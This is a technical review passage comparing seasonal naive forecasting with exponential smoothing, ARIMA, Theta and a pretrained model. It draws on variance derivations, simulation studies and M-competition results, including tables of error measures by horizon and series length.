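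| q | Seasonal naive variance (÷ σ²) | Optimal smoothing variance (÷ σ²) | Excess RMSE of seasonal naive | Optimal weight on the latest cycle | Cycles until the weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 35% | 0.10 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.37 | 24% | 0.27 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.62 | 7% | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 11.92 | 0.4% | 0.92 | 0.9 |

When drift and noise have equal variances, seasonal naive is only 7% worse than the best possible forecast. Smoothing has a large advantage only when most of the year-on-year variation is temporary, and it then has to use data from many past years. The last column uses Shephard's measure of how far back the data still matter. At q = 0.01 the measure is 23 cycles, and few businesses have 23 years of comparable monthly sales.

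The same recursion gives the error variance for shorter histories. At q = 0.1, the best forecast from a single cycle is a copy of that cycle, with an error variance of 2.1σ². The lowest possible variance falls to 1.62σ² with two cycles, 1.48σ² with three and 1.40σ² with five, close to the limit of 1.37σ². Most of the gain therefore comes within three cycles. These figures use the best weights for each length of history, which are not exactly geometric. Gardner reports that Satchell and Timmermann found geometric weights still work surprisingly well on finite histories unless q is exceptionally small.

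The weight does not need to be exactly right either. With a long history and any weight γ on the latest cycle, the variance one cycle ahead is

σ²(2γ + q)/[γ(2 − γ)].

Comparing this with (q + 2)σ² shows that smoothing with weight γ beats seasonal naive if q is less than 2γ/(1−γ). This limit is 0.5 for γ = 0.2 and 2 for γ = 0.5. A weight of 0.5 is fairly safe because its RMSE is at most about 15% above the best possible for any q, while the RMSE of seasonal naive can be up to 41% above it.

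You can estimate q from the year-on-year changes, because changes one cycle apart have a correlation of −1/(q+2). A correlation near −0.5 points to a fixed pattern, and one near zero points to a seasonal random walk.

### A fixed pattern on a wandering level

In the drifting-pattern calculation, the seasons are unrelated, so a strong November doesn't help predict December. In many series, the whole level moves instead. Suppose the seasonal pattern is fixed and the level takes a random step of variance τ² each period, with no other noise. For any horizon up to one cycle, seasonal naive copies an observation from m periods before the target date, and the level takes m steps between the two dates. The error variance is therefore mτ², whether the forecast is for next month or a year ahead.

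A forecast that adds the known seasonal pattern to the current level misses only the changes in level over the next h steps, so its error variance is hτ². Up to one season ahead, the RMSE of seasonal naive is √(m/h) times as large. For monthly data, it is 3.5 times as large one month ahead and twice as large three months ahead, and the two are equal at twelve months. At month 13, seasonal naive has to use the observation from 24 months before the target, so its error variance rises to 24τ², while that of the other forecast rises only to 13τ².

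Adding temporary noise of variance σ² to each observation makes the example more realistic. Smoothing must then estimate the level, and the seasonal naive error includes two noise terms, so its variance becomes m(k+1)τ² + 2σ². If the pattern is known and q now stands for τ²/σ², the error of the best smoothing forecast has variance σ²[1 + p + (h−1)q], with the same formula for p as before.

| Months ahead | RMSE ratio, seasonal naive to best forecast, no noise | The same ratio when noise variance is ten times the step variance |
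|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 13 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| 18 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Noise reduces smoothing's advantage at short horizons but keeps it from disappearing at twelve months, because smoothing averages out noise that seasonal naive copies. Without noise, the one-step ratio is the square root of the cycle length, √m, which is 2 for quarterly data, 2.6 for daily data with a weekly pattern and 7.2 for weekly data with a yearly pattern. A comparison of the two methods can therefore depend heavily on whether the forecast is for next week or next year.

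### Growth

Steady growth biases the seasonal naive forecast, so its errors no longer average zero. If a series grows by c per cycle, the forecast for cycle k+1 falls short by (k+1)c, which adds (k+1)²c² to the mean squared error. For a fixed seasonal pattern with noise, if annual growth equals the noise's standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is 3σ² in the first year, 6σ² in the second and 11σ² in the third, compared with 2σ² every year without growth.

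Growth biases an average of several past years more than it biases seasonal naive, because the average uses older data. A five-year average is centred three years before the first forecast year, so its squared bias is 9c², compared with c² for seasonal naive. Its error is larger than that of seasonal naive once annual growth exceeds 0.32σ. Smoothing without a trend had a larger error than seasonal naive in the quarterly example for the same reason.

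Seasonal naive with drift removes the bias but adds a little variance. With three years of monthly data and independent noise, estimating the drift c raises the error variance from 2σ² to 2.125σ² in the first forecast year, so including the drift lowers the mean squared error when annual growth exceeds about 0.35σ. The added variance is larger when the level wanders, because all twelve months then share the same random movements. These movements do not cancel in the average, so the estimate of c can include them as growth.

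### The cost of estimating more

Seasonal naive has estimation error even though it fits no parameters. In effect, it estimates each of the m seasonal values from a single observation, and the noise in that observation adds the second σ² to its error variance of 2σ². Exponential smoothing estimates those values better when the pattern is fixed and it averages two or more cycles. Its risks come from the additional choices of how fast to adapt, whether to include a trend and whether to include a seasonal pattern at all.

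Three years of monthly data provide little evidence about how fast the seasonal pattern drifts. They contain 24 year-on-year changes but only twelve pairs of changes one year apart. If the changes are independent, the estimated correlation within these pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.3. The true correlation is −0.5 for a fixed pattern and 0 for a seasonal random walk, so a program can easily choose a γ far from the best one. On a seasonal random walk, γ = 0.2 raises the RMSE by 67%, so a poor estimate can lose more than the 41% that smoothing could gain at most on a fixed pattern.

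Including a trend when the data has none also increases forecast error. If you fit a straight line to 36 months of trendless noise, the error in the slope adds 0.22σ² to the forecast variance 12 months ahead and 0.44σ² 24 months ahead. These figures leave out the seasonal pattern and give all 36 months equal weight. Holt's trend relies more on recent data, so it is usually noisier, and damping it limits the added error.

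Automatic smoothing can also lose to seasonal naive when it leaves out a real pattern. With three years of monthly data, the AICc favors a seasonal model only if it cuts squared errors by 73%. If the pattern is fixed and has no smooth rise and fall for simple smoothing to follow, a seasonal model achieves that cut, on average, only when the seasonal variance A is above about 1.5σ². But seasonal naive beats a flat forecast when A is above σ², so between those values the program tends to choose a forecast that is worse than copying last year. At A = 1.25σ², for example, the error variance is about 2.3σ² for the flat forecast and 2σ² for seasonal naive. Averaging each month over the three years would have given 1.33σ², so the loss comes entirely from the selection step.

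The amount of history needed therefore depends on the noise. In *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) work out the bare minimum for three kinds of seasonal model but warn that reaching it does not ensure adequate estimates. They criticize published tables of sample sizes as too simple. In *Forecasting very short time series*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos likewise see no justification for the popular minimum of 30 observations. Forecast Pro, a commercial forecasting program, does not fit a seasonal pattern to less than two years of data. According to its documentation, the forecasts are likely to be poor if the series is seasonal.

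A smoother seasonal pattern can be described with fewer coefficients. In *Fitting models to short time series*, Hyndman suggests using Fourier terms, which are pairs of sine and cosine waves, when the seasonal period m is large relative to the sample. For a fixed pattern with noise of variance σ², estimating p coefficients by least squares from T observations in complete cycles gives a forecast error variance of σ²(1 + p/T). Estimating twelve monthly averages from 36 observations gives 1.33σ². Estimating an overall mean and two pairs of waves takes five coefficients and gives 1.14σ², provided that the true pattern is smooth enough for two pairs to describe it, which a single sharp December peak is not.

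### Shrinking noisy seasonal estimates

Estimated seasonal patterns tend to look stronger than the true ones. Each seasonal estimate from n cycles contains noise of variance v = σ²/n, so the estimates have an expected spread of A + v, not A. A month that appears to be far above average is probably there partly by luck. The best correction multiplies each estimated departure from the average by

w = A/(A + v).

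This correction pulls an additive seasonal term towards 0, and the corresponding correction pulls a multiplicative factor towards 1. Both values mean no seasonality. Forecasters call these corrections shrinkage or damping.

Suppose the true seasonal departures have a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and there are four years of data. Then A and v are both 25, w is 0.5, and shrinkage cuts the mean squared error of the seasonal estimates from 25 to 12.5. Most of the forecast error comes from future noise, so the forecast error variance falls only from 125 to 112.5, which lowers the RMSE by 5%. Seasonal naive would have an error variance of 200 on the same series.

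*Shrinkage estimators of time series seasonal factors* (Miller and Williams, 2003) proposed two ways to estimate how much to shrink seasonal factors. Both gave better seasonal factors than classical decomposition in simulations, sometimes by a wide margin, and better forecasts on monthly series from the first M competition. The best method depended on the series, and the paper gives guidelines for choosing between the two.

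Miller and Williams (2004) tested X-12-ARIMA, a widely used seasonal adjustment program, in simulations of 90 kinds of monthly series. The program consistently overestimated seasonal variation by about the amount that statistical theory predicts. Damping reduced the estimation error by as much as 79%, and helped most where noise was large compared with the seasonal variation. On 1,428 real monthly series, damping reduced the average percentage error of the forecasts by between 1.4% and 4.9%, depending on the forecast horizon, and improved forecasts for 59–65% of the series. Given the worked example, we would expect damping to reduce forecast error much less than estimation error.

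The average may also hide differences between series. *Seasonal adjustment perspectives on "Damping seasonal factors"* (2004), a commentary on that work, counted only about 500 of the 1,428 series as seasonal with a multiplicative pattern. Some of the gain may have come from series with little or no true seasonal pattern, where shrinking the estimated pattern towards no seasonality is almost certain to help.

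The right amount of shrinkage depends on the strength of the pattern and the noise as well as the length of the history. In *Damped Seasonality Factors*, Armstrong describes an experiment that fits this. Armstrong and Collopy had reduced forecast errors by more than 6% on a few series by damping according to the amount of data and experts' expectations about the trend. When Miller and Williams based the damping on the number of years alone, the improvement vanished. Armstrong suspects that this rule damped too much.

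*Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* instead shrinks the smoothing parameters, so that new observations change the level, trend and season by less. This moves α and γ away from the seasonal naive corner and towards values that give a fixed pattern. The drifting-pattern calculation implies that this shrinkage should reduce error when most year-on-year variation is temporary and increase it when most is permanent.

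### Borrowing the pattern from similar series

A company with one year of sales for a new ice cream may have many years of sales for its other ice creams. Pooling uses their seasonal patterns to estimate the new one. Suppose J products each have a noisy estimate with variance v, and their true seasonal terms differ from the group's by a variance B. If you use the group average for one product, the mean squared error of the seasonal estimate is

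B(1 − 1/J) + v/J.

Pooling reduces the error whenever the variation between products, B, is smaller than the error in their individual estimates, v, however many products there are. With v = 25, B = 4 and twenty products, the group average has an error of 5.05, about a fifth of the individual error. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across products. A hot June raises the sales of every ice cream at once, and averaging across products does not remove that shared effect.

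Armstrong gives the example of averaging a brand's seasonal factors with those of its product class, and credits Bunn and Vassilopoulos with procedures and supporting evidence. Leonard (2007), in *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, recommends using both similar products and product-group totals, and provides a decision tree for choosing a modelling approach. Totals are useful because adding sales together cancels much of the independent noise. *Generalised estimators for seasonal forecasting by combining grouping with shrinkage approaches* uses both corrections, so a group's seasonal pattern can itself be shrunk towards no seasonality. Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov (2023), in *Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series*, extended the ETS classification to help forecasters share information across short series.

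Seasonal naive in its ordinary form forecasts each product without using data from the others. Its disadvantage should therefore be largest for a company that has many similar, noisy products with short histories and pools their data to fit the smoothing models. Fitting a separate smoothing model to each product also ignores the data from other products.

### Outliers

All of these variances assume noise of a stable size. A single freak observation affects the two methods differently. If a strike or a warehouse fire changes December sales by x and the series then returns to normal, seasonal naive carries all of x into next December's forecast.

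Smoothing with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 adds an error of only 0.5x to that forecast, but it also adds 0.3x to the forecast for each of the eleven months before it. Over the year, the absolute errors add up to 3.8x, compared with x for seasonal naive, and the squared errors to 1.24x², compared with x². Seasonal naive can therefore be the safer method immediately after an outlier, but the advantage does not last. By the end of June, normal observations have reduced the error in the smoothed level to about 0.04x, so the smoothing forecast for December is off by about 0.24x, while the seasonal naive forecast is still off by x.

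With a small α, exponential smoothing does better than the seasonal naive method from the start. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, its squared errors over the first year add up to only 0.2x². Correcting the freak value before forecasting helps both methods, but the forecaster must first decide that it was a one-off rather than the start of a change.

Averaging over several years does not fully protect an estimated seasonal pattern from unusual events, especially those that last for months. Williams (2007), in *Seasonality Shrinkage Procedures for Small Samples*, warns that estimated seasonal indexes are particularly sensitive to outliers and recommends shrinking them when the history is short. Long official series can be affected too. Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, found that the timing of the sharp downturn in the Great Recession distorted the estimated seasonal pattern of US employment.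 This at first raised seasonally adjusted payroll figures by slightly more than 100,000 in the first half of the year and lowered them by a similar amount in the second half, but the effect faded over the following years.

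## Simulations in which the true process is known

The variance formulas apply when the kind of model that fits the data is already known. An automatic program has to work that out from the series, and simulation can test how well it does so. Because the researcher generates the series from a known process, they can trace a poor forecast to the wrong model, too little data or noise that no method could have predicted.

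Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), and forecast each one 12 steps ahead. They compared seasonal naive, AutoETS, AutoARIMA, Theta, an equal-weight average of the last three, and TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026. They fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses before producing any forecasts. The only evidence for that order is the timestamps on their own files, because they published the protocol a day later.

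Seven of the nine processes have no seasonal pattern, so their seasonal period m is 1 and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the last value. The other two are monthly processes with m = 12, and every method except TimesFM-3 received that period. Both start from a sine wave that swings 10 units either side of a level of about 100, with random shocks that have a standard deviation of 2.

One of them is a seasonal ARIMA process. If w(t) is the year-on-year change y(t) − y(t−12), then

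w(t) = 0.6w(t−1) + 0.5w(t−12) − 0.3w(t−13) + ε(t).

If all three coefficients were zero, this would be a seasonal random walk. Here the year-on-year changes also persist from month to month and from year to year, so the seasonal pattern drifts a long way over time.

The other is an additive Holt-Winters process, ETS(A,A,A). Each shock moves the level by 30% of its size, the trend by 1% and that month's seasonal term by 20%. The level initially grows by 2.4 a year, slightly more than the standard deviation of the shocks, so seasonal naive forecasts tend to be too low.

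| Mean MASE, 12 months ahead | Cycles of data | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Theta | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA process | 2 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 4.15 | 1.32 |
| | 4 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| | 8 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 2.91 | 1.12 |
| | 16.7 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 4.16 | 1.16 |
| Exponential smoothing process | 2 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 3.15 | 1.15 |
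| | 4 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| | 8 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | 16.7 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

### Two cycles: the right model, but not enough data to fit it

With two years of data generated by an exponential smoothing process, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03, while seasonal naive, which repeats the previous year's values, had a MASE of 1.14. AutoETS had the larger error even though the true model was among the candidates it considered.

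The cause was model selection. AutoETS chose a non-seasonal form for all 200 of these series, using simple smoothing with additive errors for 117 and multiplicative errors for 83. Its forecasts were therefore flat lines through a pattern that rises and falls by 10. On the seasonal ARIMA process, it chose a seasonal form for only 17 of the 200 series.

AICc selects simple smoothing because, with 24 monthly observations, its penalty is 90 for ETS(A,N,A) and only 7.2 for simple smoothing. To be selected instead, the seasonal model has to cut the sum of squared errors by a factor of more than 31. The true form, which also has a trend, would need a factor of more than 200. On this process, simple smoothing's squared one-step errors are only about five times those of the true model. Fitting so many quantities to 24 observations makes the seasonal model's errors on those observations smaller, which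 might raise the ratio to about twelve, still far below 31.

AutoARIMA also chose no seasonal models at this length, yet it did much better than AutoETS. The shape of the pattern probably helped. A pure wave with a period of 12 satisfies y(t) = 1.73y(t−1) − y(t−2), measured from its mean, so a non-seasonal model with two autoregressive terms can continue it. The models AutoARIMA chose most often had at least two such terms. They would not have had this advantage on a pattern with one sharp December peak. Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA all did badly, and averaging them did not solve the problem. The average scored 2.47 on the smoothing process and 3.08 on the seasonal ARIMA process.

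Ebrahim and El-Kotory conclude that a model must be estimable from the available data as well as correct. In one of their later checks, they gave an ARIMA program the true form of the process and left it only the coefficients to estimate. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 24 observations, the fit still failed to converge for 156 of the 200 series. Two years of data contain twelve year-on-year changes, no two of which are a year apart, so there is almost no evidence about the coefficient of 0.5 that links one year's change to the next.

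In the extreme case, a series is too short to calculate the seasonal values. The margins of error are then infinite, according to Foresight's (2007) summary of the article by Hyndman and Kostenko. Two years of monthly data are enough to calculate twelve averages, but too few to justify a seasonal model under the AICc.

In their protocol, Ebrahim and El-Kotory predicted that the correctly specified classical models would beat TimesFM-3, by the widest margin at 24 observations, but the opposite happened. TimesFM-3 almost matched seasonal naive on the smoothing process and came second to it on the seasonal ARIMA process.

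The absolute MASE values at this length are imprecise because the denominator is calculated from only twelve year-on-year changes. This imprecision affects the comparison between methods much less.

### Four cycles or more

The result on the smoothing process reversed with two more years of data. AutoETS chose a seasonal form for every series with 48 observations, and its error was 33% lower than seasonal naive's. The reduction changed little with longer series, at 29% for eight years and 35% for nearly seventeen.

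On the seasonal ARIMA process, AutoETS chose a seasonal form for 98% of the series with four cycles, but its error was still 68% higher than seasonal naive's. It probably set the seasonal smoothing parameter γ too low, because four years contain only three year-on-year changes for each month, which is little evidence that the seasonal pattern is drifting. Theta had a similar error, which is consistent with this explanation because it keeps the pattern fixed.

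AutoARIMA could select the true form of this process. For the 200 series with 48 observations, it always selected a seasonal model, and the true form was its most common choice, though for only 52 series. At that length it was no more accurate than seasonal naive, but its error was 12% lower than seasonal naive's with eight cycles and 16% lower with nearly seventeen. The equation for w(t) implies that a forecaster who knew the coefficients would have an average error about 16% below seasonal naive's, so AutoARIMA had essentially reached the limit. On series of 96 observations, AutoARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series, compared with 0.1 seconds for AutoETS and 0.003 seconds for seasonal naive.

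Theta became less accurate on the seasonal ARIMA process as the history grew, with its MASE rising from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200. Its classical decomposition estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from all the data, so each extra year adds observations from an older pattern that no longer applies. On this process, simply averaging the same month over sixteen years would give about 3.9 times the error of copying the latest year, close to Theta's ratio. Switching from multiplicative to additive decomposition made little difference. On the smoothing process, where the pattern drifts more slowly, Theta beat seasonal naive with four or more cycles of history.

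### Checks on the software and the assumptions

Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated the two seasonal experiments with the forecast package in R and got the same result for two cycles of data. The R version of ETS had a MASE of 3.30 on the smoothing process, where it chose a seasonal form for none of the series, and 3.95 on the seasonal ARIMA process, where it chose one for 13%. The R version of Theta had a MASE of 4.09 on the longest seasonal ARIMA series.

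The check also exposed a fault in AutoETS from StatsForecast, the Python package used for the main results. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 observations, AutoETS had a MASE of 2.41, while the R program scored 1.04 on the same series. The Python optimizer had chosen a γ near zero, which keeps the seasonal pattern almost constant, although a high γ fitted the data much better. The 2.41 in the table is therefore the result of a software failure and is not evidence about exponential smoothing itself.

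Even without the fault, AutoETS doesn't beat seasonal naive on this process. The R program scored 1.04 with eight cycles and 1.06 with nearly seventeen, while seasonal naive scored 1.01 and 1.05. When the pattern drifts this much, a good fit moves the parameters of exponential smoothing towards the values that make it identical to seasonal naive.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory drew new parameters at random for every series to test whether the results depended on the chosen settings. The seasonal swing ranged from 5 to 20 and the standard deviation of the shocks from 1 to 5. They also tried heavy-tailed shocks and outliers that moved about 3% of the training observations by four to six standard deviations. The table gives AutoETS's error on the smoothing process with two cycles, divided by seasonal naive's.

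| Version | AutoETS error ÷ seasonal naive error |
|---|---|
| Original fixed parameters | 2.66 |
| Random parameters | 2.03 |
| Random parameters, heavy-tailed shocks | 2.05 |
| Random parameters, outliers | 1.91 |
| Random parameters, heavy-tailed shocks and outliers | 1.95 |

Seasonal naive kept a large lead in every version. Outliers narrowed the lead slightly, as expected, since seasonal naive copies them into the forecast.

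Seasonal naive loses its lead if nobody supplies the period. In another version of the simulation, the classical methods used m = 12 only when the seasonality test from the M4 benchmarks detected seasonality. That test needs at least three cycles, so with 24 observations every series counted as non-seasonal and seasonal naive repeated the last value. Its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process rose from 1.09 to 4.26, compared with 2.30 for AutoARIMA and 1.45 for TimesFM-3.

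Ebrahim and El-Kotory justify supplying the period by arguing that an analyst usually knows when data are monthly. But an analyst can know that without knowing whether the data have a yearly pattern. The main design supplied m = 12 only for series with such a pattern, so it never tested how much copying last year's values reduces forecast accuracy when there is no seasonality.

### Worst cases and prediction intervals

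In the main 12-step experiment, "seasonal naive" had the largest relative error of the six methods, at 5.65 times the error of the best method. This occurred with 48 observations from a logistic growth curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The seasonal period m is 1 for this process, so the method is the same as the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Copying values from a year earlier would have been worse. On the same curve without noise, the last value misses the next twelve by about 16 on average, while values from a year earlier miss by about 33.

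On the two seasonal processes, seasonal naive's error was at most 1.66 times that of the best method, while AutoETS's reached 3.50 times. AutoETS had its highest ratio with two cycles of data, and seasonal naive had its highest with nearly seventeen cycles of the smoothing process, where the other methods could use the long history.

The difference between the two methods' worst cases narrows in longer forecasts. Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated the processes again with a 48-step horizon and compared worst cases across all of them except the growth curve. Over the first 12 steps, the worst ratio to the best method was 1.66 for seasonal naive and 3.49 for AutoETS. Over steps 25 to 48, the ratios were 1.87 for seasonal naive and 1.67 for AutoETS.

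The study also checked how often 80% prediction intervals contained the actual values. In the 48-step experiment, seasonal naive's intervals contained 80.5% of them over the first 12 steps and 75.3% over steps 25 to 48. These are averages of cases where coverage was much too high and cases where it was much too low. In the main experiment, seasonal naive's coverage for a given process and length differed from 80% by an average of 14.4 percentage points, the most of any method, compared with 10.1 for AutoETS. Most of those processes are non-seasonal, so the 14.4-point figure mainly reflects the plain naive forecast.

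On the seasonal processes, AutoETS's intervals missed too often, containing 66% of the values from the seasonal ARIMA process and 69% from the smoothing process. The interval score adds ten times the size of any miss to the interval's width, so lower is better. Averaged over the four lengths, seasonal naive scored 4.58 and AutoETS 11.04 on the seasonal ARIMA process. On the smoothing process, they scored 4.64 and 6.51. The AutoETS averages include its failure with two cycles and, on the seasonal ARIMA process, the software fault.

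### A sudden change in level

None of the seasonal series in that study had a permanent jump in level. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, tested the effect of such a jump on simulated monthly series of 144 observations from a seasonal ARIMA process. They generated each series twice from the same random numbers, once without a jump and once with a single jump of three times the typical standard deviation, so any difference in forecast errors is due to the jump. The authors work at Nixtla, which develops the AutoETS program they used.

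A jump affected seasonal naive forecasts only if it fell within the last twelve months of training data. Any jump six or more months before the forecast began made AutoETS slightly less accurate, because AutoETS fits its parameters to the whole history. But when the jump came six months before the forecast, AutoETS was still far more accurate than seasonal naive.

The seasonal naive method forecasts each month by copying the value for the same month in the last observed year. If only the last six observations come after the jump, its forecasts for months 1 to 6 and 13 to 18 repeat values from before it. Twelve of the eighteen forecasts in this experiment would therefore miss the jump. AutoETS has six observations from which to update its level, and it applies the new level to every month.

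### A seasonal pattern that never changes

In *‘Horses for Courses’ in Demand Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Makridakis and colleagues simulated monthly series with a fixed multiplicative pattern, shaped like the average seasonal curve of monthly series in the M3 competition. They scaled the pattern to six strengths, from no seasonality to an average change of 20% between neighbouring months, and combined these with six settings each for trend, cycle, noise and length (36 to 144 observations). They generated 10,000 series for each combination and used most methods to forecast more than 77 million series, 18 months ahead.

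The study includes the plain naive forecast, Naive2 and Holt-Winters, but not seasonal naive. You can still read seasonal naive's error at one horizon, twelve months ahead, because the plain naive forecast then repeats a value from the same calendar month, as seasonal naive does. Naive2 also gives the same forecast at that horizon, because it removes and restores the same seasonal factor. The table gives symmetric percentage errors, which divide each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

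| Months ahead | 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | Average, 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 (same as seasonal naive at 12) | 5.36 | 6.45 | 6.60 | 7.96 | 6.67 |
| Holt-Winters | 4.69 | 5.76 | 6.98 | 8.57 | 6.59 |
| Holt on adjusted data | 4.67 | 5.58 | 6.53 | 7.70 | 6.20 |
| Damped trend on adjusted data | 4.61 | 5.42 | 5.96 | 6.93 | 5.78 |
| Theta | 4.62 | 5.32 | 5.89 | 6.65 | 5.69 |

At twelve months, seasonal naive had a lower error than Holt-Winters (6.60 versus 6.98) but a higher error than the damped trend method and Theta. Holt-Winters seems to have done badly because of how it estimates the seasonal pattern and because it does not damp the trend. Estimating the pattern by decomposition, which suits a fixed pattern, cut the error from 6.98 to 6.53, and damping the trend as well cut it to 5.96.

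Seasonal naive would probably have compared less well at shorter horizons. The cycle in these series makes their level wander, so copying last year's values gives about the same error at every horizon up to twelve months. One month ahead, that error would be near 6.6, far above Holt-Winters's 4.69.

Petropoulos and colleagues then used regression to measure how each feature of the data affected accuracy. Noise mattered most for every method except the plain naive forecast, for which seasonality mattered most. Longer histories improved most methods only slightly. This is consistent with the large effect of length in the 2026 study, because the shortest series in the simulations by Petropoulos and colleagues had three cycles, and the methods that used decomposition did not require choosing a seasonal model by AICc.

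### How closely simulated series resemble real ones

A simulation can show that a method fails under stated conditions, and often why it fails, but it can't show how common those conditions are. Ebrahim and El-Kotory's series have no holidays, measurement errors or changes in the way a business operates, and their only seasonal period is twelve.

The simulated series were compared with 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition on their predictability, strength of trend, strength of seasonality, and correlation between successive changes. An M4 series counted as covered if at least one simulated series was about as close to it as other M4 series usually are. The original design covered 48.5% of the M4 series, and the random parameters raised this to 75.8%. The M4 series tended to have stronger trends than the simulated ones.

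Researchers took the ten simulated series most similar to each M4 series and used them to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with AutoARIMA. The correlation between prediction and outcome was only 0.06, so even close matches were little help in predicting which method would do better.

The failure with two cycles does not carry over directly to real data either. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory cut the M4 series to their last 24 observations, AutoETS had a smaller average error than seasonal naive. The strength of the simulated seasonal patterns probably explains part of the difference. At the start of both seasonal processes, the variance of the pattern is more than twelve times that of the shocks, so leaving the pattern out greatly increases the forecast error. Many real monthly series have much weaker patterns.

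## The M competitions on monthly, quarterly and hourly series

The M competitions, named after their founder, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, test methods on large collections of real series, mostly from business and economics. The organisers withhold the end of each series, ask entrants to forecast it from the earlier part, and score all the forecasts in the same way. In the fourth competition, they released the withheld values about five weeks after entries closed, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page.

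| | M1 (1982) | M3 (2000) | M4 (2018) | Periods forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly series | 617 | 1,428 | 48,000 | 18 |
| Quarterly series | 203 | 756 | 24,000 | 8 |
| Yearly series | 181 | 645 | 23,000 | 6 |
| Weekly series | | | 359 | 13 |
| Daily series | | | 4,227 | 14 |
| Hourly series | | | 414 | 48 |
| Other series | | 174 | | 8 |
| Total | 1,001 | 3,003 | 100,000 | |
| Naive benchmarks | Naive, Naive2 | Naive2 | Naive, seasonal naive, Naive2 | |

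The organisers forecast each series from only one starting date, so the ranking depends partly on what happened in the held-out years. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) moved the starting date through the yearly series of M3 and M4 and found that the ranking of methods could change.

### M1 and M3

Makridakis, Winkler and seven co-authors reported the first competition in 1982. Experts in each of 24 methods forecast up to 1,001 series, and the scores included average percentage errors, squared errors and ranks. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) recounts that simple methods such as exponential smoothing were often more accurate than complex ones. The naive benchmarks did not include seasonal naive, only the plain naive forecast and Naive2, which repeats the last seasonally adjusted value and restores the seasonal pattern.

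M3 kept only Naive2. The competition's best-known measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* lists the M3 scores by horizon.

| sMAPE in M3, by periods ahead | 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | Average, 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Holt | 9.0 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| Simple smoothing | 9.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
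| ARIMA (Box-Jenkins) | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |

Only the monthly series have forecasts for period 12. Naive2 and seasonal naive give the same forecast at that horizon, so both had an sMAPE of 16.0. The damped trend's error was 13% lower, and simple smoothing's was 9% lower.

Exponential smoothing was more accurate than seasonal naive even at twelve months, a horizon that in theory suits seasonal naive. This suggests that averaging out noise and projecting a cautious trend both helped.

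### M4 and its benchmarks

The fourth competition ran from January to May 2018. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, describe it as an extension of the earlier ones, with more series, more methods and, for the first time, prediction intervals. The organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average, or OWA:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / Naive2's sMAPE + MASE / Naive2's MASE),

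where each sMAPE and MASE is an average over all the series. Naive2 therefore has an OWA of 1 by definition. Seasonal naive is another of the benchmarks and also supplies the denominator of MASE. The organisers' main benchmark for entrants was "Comb", the average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, count only 17 entries that beat the benchmarks.

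The M4 organisers set the seasonal period m to 12 for monthly, 4 for quarterly and 24 for hourly data, but to 1 for yearly, weekly and daily data. With m = 1, the naive, seasonal naive and Naive2 forecasts all equal the last observation, so they score identically on those 27,586 series. M4 therefore tests seasonal naive as a seasonal method only on the monthly, quarterly and hourly series. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, learned the values of m only after it had ended.

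The table shows the organisers' scores for their statistical benchmarks. The OWAs for each frequency come from applying the formula to that frequency's scores.

| | sMAPE, all series | MASE, all series | OWA, all series | OWA, quarterly | OWA, monthly | OWA, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14.2 | 2.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 3.59 |
| Seasonal naive | 14.7 | 2.06 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
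| Naive2 | 13.6 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.1 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Holt | 13.8 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.74 |
| Damped trend | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
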